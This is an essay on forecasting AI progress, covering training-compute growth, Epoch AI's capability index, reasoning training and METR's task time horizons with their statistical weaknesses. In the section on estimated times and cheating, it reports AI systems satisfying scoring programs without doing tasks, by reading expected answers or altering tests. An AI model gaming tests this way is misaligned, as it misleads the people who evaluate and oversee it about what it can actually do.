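The largest known training run by mid-2025 was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that July. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI, estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 3,300 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. The two models are 92.7 months apart. At the pace OpenAI reported in 2018, compute would have doubled 27.3 times in that period, growing by a factor of 160 million.

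The result depends on where the forecast starts. In *AI and Compute*, a Georgetown University study, Lohn and Musser (2022) used a trendline with the same slope but at a much lower level, presumably because it runs through the middle of the data rather than the record holders.

| Basis of the forecast | Compute in July 2025 (FLOP) | Relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months | 2.4 × 10³¹ | 48,000 |
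| AlphaGo Zero, tenfold growth each year | 7.9 × 10³⁰ | 16,000 |
| Lohn and Musser's trendline | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 900 |
| AlphaGo Zero, doubling every two years | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.004 |
| Estimate for Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

The Grok 4 estimate relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague, but no plausible error would close a gap of several hundredfold. Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the same rates, a run 48,000 times as large would cost about $24 trillion and use roughly half the electricity the world generates in a year.

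The slowdown began almost immediately. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the 2018 pace, it would have used nearly 600 times as much. In 2021, Lyzhov calculated in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* that staying on the trend would take a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 to $1.5 billion. Lohn and Musser's figure of a 600,000-fold rise since AlexNet works out to one doubling every 4.8 months, although they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted until GPT-3.

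### Why the early pace was so fast

AlexNet was trained on two gaming GPUs that sold for about $500 each. OpenAI estimated that by 2018 the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars. If it cost $5 million, spending on hardware had grown 5,000-fold, and longer runs and better chips supplied the remaining factor of 60 in training compute. Spending could grow that much because it started at about $1,000, whereas another 5,000-fold increase would raise the hardware cost to $25 billion.

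The period used to fit the trend also began just as researchers were learning to train on GPUs. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large results from the next two years used 10 to 100. After that, new methods let researchers use many more at once. AlphaGo Zero suited these methods unusually well because it learned from games against itself, which many chips could play at the same time. The trend does not depend on this extreme case. A Google experiment in late 2016, in which software searched for good network designs, used 3,800 to 5,300 times AlexNet's compute, which still gives a doubling time of only about four months.

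Two months after OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser later worked out when, using Google's cloud rates to calculate when the largest training run on their trendline would cost as much as some famous projects.

| Comparison | Cost | Date on the trendline |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
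| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| Apollo program, one year at its share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | over $20 trillion | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips would barely have changed these dates. If the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. At a 3.4-month doubling time, costs rise tenfold in 11 months, so even a tenfold error in the price would shift the date by only 11 months. A larger supply of chips would also make little difference. Lohn and Musser calculated that by December 2025, training one model would take every AI chip in the world's data centres three years. With ten times as many chips, that date would move only to December 2026.

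Lohn and Musser concluded that the 2018 trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. They were right about this but too pessimistic about prices. By the estimate they considered most realistic, GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. Grok 4 used 1,600 times as much compute and cost about 107 times as much, so the price of an operation had fallen by a factor of 15 in five years. Their most optimistic case implied that it would fall by a factor of only about six. Part of the difference comes from chips that calculate with fewer digits, a technique they thought was close to its limits.

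### Fivefold growth since 2020

Later estimates describe slower but still rapid growth. In early 2022, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had doubled every six months since the start of deep learning, which is fourfold growth a year. It more recently estimated that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by about 3,000, while the 2018 pace multiplies it by about 200,000.

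The fivefold rate also depends on its starting date. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, compute grew by an average factor of only 2.9 a year, because it barely rose between 2017 and 2020. A forecaster in 2020 looking only at the previous three years might have concluded that compute had nearly stopped growing.

The data are also worse than in 2018, when OpenAI could calculate compute from published papers and check most results with their authors. Companies now disclose little. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a wide range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because the estimate relies mainly on comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Such estimates are scarce for leading models released after early 2025, so nobody outside the companies can be sure that the fivefold rate still holds.

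### How long money, chips and power allow growth

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) covers all the compute that AI companies use, including research and serving customers as well as training. OpenAI's total grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the world's stock because it started with a small share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

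Suppose the two companies have 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep up fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even as chips improve. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. If it starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubles annually, it reaches $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

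Some constraints are already visible. The price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because demand exceeded supply. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in each of the previous two years, to 1.9 gigawatts. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and reaching 12, for example, would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year. It is harder to say when data will become a limit. Developers need more high-quality text and more practice problems to train their models on.

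None of this implies a plateau like the one in aircraft speed. Even if spending stopped rising, companies would still add new and better chips every year, so their total compute would keep growing for some time, though more slowly.

### Smaller models trained on more text

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 had 175 billion. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser imagined a GPT-4 with a hundred times as many, 17.5 trillion, that would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days to train, or about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but outside reports put it at under two trillion parameters. GPT-4's training compute was much closer to Lohn and Musser's figure, probably between 1 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

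Developers had found a better use for the compute. For a standard language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that the model reads in training. A developer can therefore spend the same compute on a large model and a little text, or on a small model and a lot of text. DeepMind compared the two options in March 2022. Its model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher but read almost five times as much text.

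The last column of the table gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The table's scores come from Epoch AI's data up to December 2025.

| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
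| Gopher | 2021 | 280 | 0.3 | 5 × 10²³ | 104 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 | 1.4 | 6 × 10²³ | 111 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 | 0.8 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 115 |
| Qwen2-72B | 2024 | 72 | 7 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 125 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 73 | 18 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 129 |

The scores for the oldest models are uncertain, and the ranges for Gopher and Chinchilla overlap. Still, someone who followed only parameter counts would have seen no progress between Gopher and Qwen2.5-72B, even though compute grew 16-fold and their scores differ by 25 points.

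### Reasoning training and GPT-5

Compute is also an input that developers can learn to use more efficiently. According to Lohn and Musser, researchers in 2018 could match AlexNet's performance with a twenty-fifth of the compute it had needed in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. AI progress therefore doesn't necessarily speed up or slow down when growth in compute does.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to behave usefully. Until 2024, pre-training typically took about 100 times as much compute as post-training.

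In September 2024, OpenAI released the first models with a new kind of post-training called reasoning training. The model works through problems step by step, and the training reinforces attempts that end in a correct answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this allows a developer to cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training. The model also writes more before it answers, so some of the computation moves from training to use and is not included in training compute.

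GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, scored 137.6 on the index. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already reached 142.7 two months earlier. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI then applied reasoning training to a smaller model because competitors left it no time to do so at the scale of GPT-4.5. The result, GPT-5, scored 150. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

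Other companies made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. If their compute had grown fivefold a year, they would have used 56 times as much as GPT-4. The largest training runs kept growing at about that rate, but often did not produce the best models.

Reasoning training will not save compute in this way for long. By one estimate, developers can increase the compute used for it tenfold every four months. If that compute starts at 1% of pre-training, it matches pre-training after eight months. At that point, tripling it roughly doubles the compute for the whole run, and further growth again depends on money and chips. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

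### Narayanan's aircraft comparison

In May 2024 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, compared AI with aircraft speed, which rose for decades and then stopped rising. He thought that scaling, or improving models by making them bigger, had more likely than not already run out. A month later, he and Kapoor gave reasons in their essay series *AI hype*. They argued that people misread the research on scaling, which predicts how well a bigger model will guess the next word but not which new abilities it will have. They also thought that developers were close to using up the available high-quality text, and that customers wanted smaller, cheaper models.

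The evidence at the time supported him. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 had led Epoch AI's index for about a year, longer than any model since. The table uses scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, which differ slightly from those in earlier editions.

| Released | Model | Reasoning training | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | No | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | No | 126.5 |
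| May 2024 | GPT-4o | No | 128.8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | Yes | 142.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | No | 137.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Yes | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 162.5 |

The best score rose by less than three points in the fourteen months before Narayanan's comparison and by almost 34 in the next twenty-five months. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and found a slope of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. The date of the change is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

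That interval ends just before the first reasoning models appeared, but they could still be the cause, because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, the fitted line would start climbing before the jump and date the change too early. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found such a jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as for other models. Reasoning training may not be the whole explanation, because models without it also improved quickly in mid-2024. Their best score rose by 5.5 points between GPT-4o in May and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October.

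The acceleration in the index may also be limited to certain kinds of task. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures, all weighted towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily apply reasoning training. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The index has no natural unit, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not represent the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 160.

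Narayanan was right that developers would stop making models much bigger, and he anticipated GPT-5 with his point about smaller models. But he was wrong that progress from scaling had probably run out. The best scores among models without reasoning training rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and reasoning models have since improved by 14 points a year. AI in 2024 resembled aviation when propellers were nearing their limit and jets were about to take over, rather than aviation after 1965, because developers had a successor method almost ready and investors were eager to pay for it.

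Narayanan himself soon became more cautious. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, responded in December 2024 to news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Many people in the industry had suddenly changed their minds about scaling. The essay called it premature to declare scaling dead, and expected rapid but uneven gains from models that compute for longer before they answer. It also argued that such gains have little direct effect on society, because companies need time to build products and people need time to adopt them. Frazier and Kapoor (2025) discussed these obstacles to adoption seven months later on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. A higher score on Epoch AI's index is little evidence either way about adoption, since the index measures what models can do in tests, not how much people use them.

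## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

Most tests of AI systems give a percentage score, which cannot exceed 100. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, instead measures the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete. Task length has no upper limit, so it can grow exponentially for as long as progress lasts.

### Why percentage scores extrapolate badly

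In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can work out without instructions. The best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

An exponential through the first two scores predicts about 120% for early September, and a straight line predicts 40%. A logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100% does much better, predicting about 66%. But nobody could have drawn any of these curves in March, when there was only one score. The logistic curve is also useless for forecasting further progress, because it can only show how soon systems will solve all the games.

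Scores can jump like this when most of a test's questions are about equally hard, because a small improvement then takes a system from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. Scores also depend on the software around a model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) notes that METR developed its measure partly because a bounded score cannot show whether growth is exponential. Joining several tests together does not help much. Researchers replace each test with a harder one once AI systems have mastered it, and the new scores are not comparable with the old ones (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*).

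### From timed people to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Its common scale is the time that a skilled person needs for a task, so very easy and very hard tasks can appear on the same graph. The method has four steps:

1. METR pays people to attempt each task and times them. They are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they generally get the same instructions as the AI systems. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours.
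2. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. METR now uses six runs per task, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for the original study.
3. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve passes through 50%.
4. METR plots the horizons against the systems' release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

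The curve in the third step is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% time horizon and β a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. It describes how one system copes with short and long tasks, not how anything grows over time. The table shows the result for a system with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86.

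| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and a system can be much more reliable on some than on others. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 completed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

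The next table shows how the horizon has grown. The first five rows come from METR (2026), which published new estimates that January using 228 tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Date | System | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
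| April 2025 | o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| March 2026 (tested) | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered its estimates for recent systems by up to 20%. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate that correction.

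METR estimates each system's horizon without using its release date, so the formula does not build exponential growth into these numbers, and the regularity of the trend is a real finding about this set of tasks. Ge and colleagues report that METR's straight line had an R² of 0.98 on the original data, although the earlier aircraft example shows that a high R² is weak evidence that a trend will continue.

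### How the fitting window changes the forecast

METR's January table gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go. Forecasts often use a task of 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, as a benchmark. That is 31 times Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, so the horizon has to double 4.97 times to reach it. The table starts from that horizon in late November 2025.

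| Data since | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year | Horizon in early September 2026 | Date of 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 3.6-fold | 14 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 | 6.9-fold | 24 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 | 17-fold | 49 hours | February 2027 |

All three forecasts come earlier than the one that first drew attention to the trend. In July 2025, Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* reported that AI systems might complete month-long tasks by 2030. METR's Megan Kinniment warned that bottlenecks in technology or data could slow progress.

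The choice of window affects the date more than the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.5's horizon does. Changing the window moves the date by up to 17 months, while setting the horizon to either end of its confidence interval moves the date in the middle row by four or five months.

The shortest window reflects the most recent progress but contains few systems. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no range for the doubling time since 2024. The choice of tasks also affects the result. With its older set of 170 tasks, METR found a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which would move the last date in the table from February to May 2027. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

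Progress in 2025 was fast, but slower than some people had thought possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on the tasks METR used at the time. He calculated that the horizon's doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024.

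A later measurement allows a rough check of the three forecasts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon in early September lies between the forecasts from the two shorter windows and is nearly three times the forecast from the longest. This supports the view that progress sped up after 2023, but METR also changed its tasks again, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable.

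Other forecasters now use these doubling times as inputs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the horizon trend, which he describes as a doubling every four to seven months, to estimate how quickly AI systems could take over AI research. In 49% of his simulations, AI progress eventually keeps accelerating without more computers or researchers. His largest source of uncertainty is how quickly AI systems become more efficient, rather than how quickly the horizon grows.

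### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks it completes, because the failures show where its abilities end. In the January 2026 set, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer. Once a system can do nearly all the shorter ones, its estimated horizon depends largely on those 31.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all 31 tasks take 16 hours and that β is again 0.86. The formula then gives these horizons:

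| Long tasks completed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 16 of 31 | 17 hours |
| 24 of 31 | 67 hours |
| 28 of 31 | 215 hours |
| 29 of 31 | 360 hours |
| 30 of 31 | 840 hours |
| 31 of 31 | no finite value |

Going from 29 to 30 successes more than doubles the horizon, so one lucky run or faulty task could look like months of progress. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but any particular set of tasks can only measure horizons up to a certain length. Near that limit, the measure has the same weakness as a percentage score.

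METR had tried to prevent this problem. Its January update increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement was imprecise. David Rein of METR called it "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

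Longer tasks are hard to make. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them all in an hour. Timing several experts on a task that takes weeks is also expensive.

### Estimated times and cheating

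*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of its tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, and instead used expert estimates of how long the tasks take. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the trend line moves up, but its slope stays the same, as it would for any error that affects all tasks by the same factor. Errors that grow with task length do change the slope. Suppose the horizon appears to rise from 1 to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If the 16-hour tasks really take eight hours, there were only three doublings, and each took 5.3 months.

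*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR suspects an error in the opposite direction, because its contractors know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day.

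The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers. If so, METR underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the horizon is growing faster than the chart shows.

AI systems also sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, for example by reading the expected answer or altering the test. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and human reviewers decide how to score them. The estimated horizon is generally lowest when these runs count as failures, higher when they are left out, and highest when they count as successes.

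In June 2026, METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimated its time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is at least 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the rate since 2023. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

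METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take with a curve that could bend anywhere but not fall as tasks got longer.

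Researchers found that difficulty rises steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. A system that can do three-minute tasks is therefore already close to doing many half-hour ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that their curves were not merely fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their two models predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, though by small margins. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give almost the same results, so the criticism applies mainly to an earlier part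 of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

METR had previously looked for such bends by fitting a separate flexible curve to each system, but these curves predicted no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because each curve was fitted to too little data, whereas theirs combines the results of all the systems.

They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes, using item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates at the same time. When they rescaled these ability scores to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how systems compare on its tasks, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

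Nguyen and Fithian had data only for tasks of up to 30 hours. They see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily for longer tasks, and suggest that the curve could become unusually flat or steep again. A forecast of when the horizon will reach 167 hours assumes that difficulty keeps rising steadily up to that length.

### Higher reliability and untidy work

Few employers would accept an assistant that fails half the time, so METR also publishes an 80% time horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives this as about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the formula's example above, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does, or about ten months later at the rate since 2023.

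Many jobs need more than 80% reliability. For the system with a one-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 17 seconds. METR does not publish such figures, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences. A program can score every task, none involves other people or AI agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs. It compares its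 two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. It also reports that AI systems do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the overall quality of their work.

Internal data from AI companies now allow comparisons between the chart and ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents independently completed tasks for the company's researchers.

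| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough horizons if we treat the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. These horizons are far shorter than those on METR's own tasks, but they still grow rapidly, so Witkin's conclusion seems too strong.

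On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, which suggests that OpenAI's agents improved much more on hard tasks than in reliability on easy ones. This estimate is shaky, because it extends the curves to tasks far shorter than those in the table. But Naam also arrives at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and emphasises how slowly this figure has grown. For Google he gives about nine minutes. He calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

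Part of this gap comes from using different people's working times to measure task length. An OpenAI researcher knows the project well and may need much less time for a task than METR's contractors would. Naam cites estimates that this difference could account for up to a factor of ten, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Differences between fields are larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. The trends were similarly exponential, but the time horizons differed greatly. For questions about videos, the time a person needed poorly predicted whether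 an AI system would succeed, so a time horizon meant little.

### Tasks that require judgment

METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgment. In one, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, AI systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

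Reasoning training relies on answers that a computer can check. It is harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what a good answer looks like, or when it takes months to find out whether an answer was good, as with choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in 2024 that people misread the research on scaling, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that AI systems fell short on them.

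## Rival curves through the same AI data

Forecasters have fitted very different curves to almost the same METR time horizons, which run from GPT-2 in 2019 to the systems of 2025. One levels off, another grows exponentially at a steady rate, and a third becomes infinite before 2030.

The simplest curve is a steady exponential. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses one to extend METR's 80% horizon to the end of 2030, fitting a straight line to the horizon's logarithm. The paper uses only the 10 of METR's 32 systems with "gpt" in their names, which excludes all the Claude models as well as o1 and o3. METR estimated that the 80% horizon doubled about every 7.5 months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would grow 290-fold between November 2025 and the end of 2030.

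### An S-curve already past its midpoint

Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to the 15 systems that METR counted as state of the art, the most recent being GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. METR had reported that such a fit puts the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared in February 2026.

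A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of about 1.5 hours in April 2025 and GPT-5 about 2.3 hours in August, so this curve's ceiling must be between 3 and 4.6 hours.

The paper compares this curve with METR's exponential and with three versions of a model that separates reasoning from a system's other abilities. The typical miss in the table below is the square root of the published error, assumed to be in minutes.

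| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) | What the fit matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 | Horizons |
| Base and reasoning, S-curves | 203.69 | 14 | Success on each task |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 | Logarithms of horizons |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 | Success on each task |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 | Success on each task |

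The S-curve's error of 27 is not comparable with the exponential's 340. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve's parameters to minimise exactly this error. METR chose its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so there is no reason to expect it to have the smaller error on a different measure. The largest horizons count most in any fit to raw values, so the S-curve mostly reflects the last few systems. It also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two.

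The model in the bottom row has more than eight times the error of METR's curve, which shows how much the fitting method matters. That model becomes a single exponential when the contribution of reasoning is set close to zero, so it would have fit at least as well as METR's curve if both fits had minimised the same error.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They say they set out to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

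### Base models multiplied by reasoning

Their more elaborate model treats a system's horizon as a product:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here b is the capability of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The reasoning term applies only to systems trained to reason. In the paper's preferred version, b and r are both logistic curves. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models, soon after the first reasoning model appeared, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and then level off.

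Several technologies that each level off can together produce what looks like one long exponential if their effects multiply. For example, three technologies that each raise capability by 50% a year together raise it about 3.4-fold a year. Growth falls to 2.25-fold a year when the first levels off, falls to 1.5-fold when the second does, and stops when the third does. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of technologies with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth continues at a constant percentage only if new technologies arrive as the old ones level off.

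They therefore read METR's forecast as predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming. Anyone who extrapolated the airspeed record in 1965 was likewise assuming that engine breakthroughs would continue. They count reasoning training as the only major AI breakthrough since 2019, so there is little basis for predicting when the next one will come.

### The systems METR measured next

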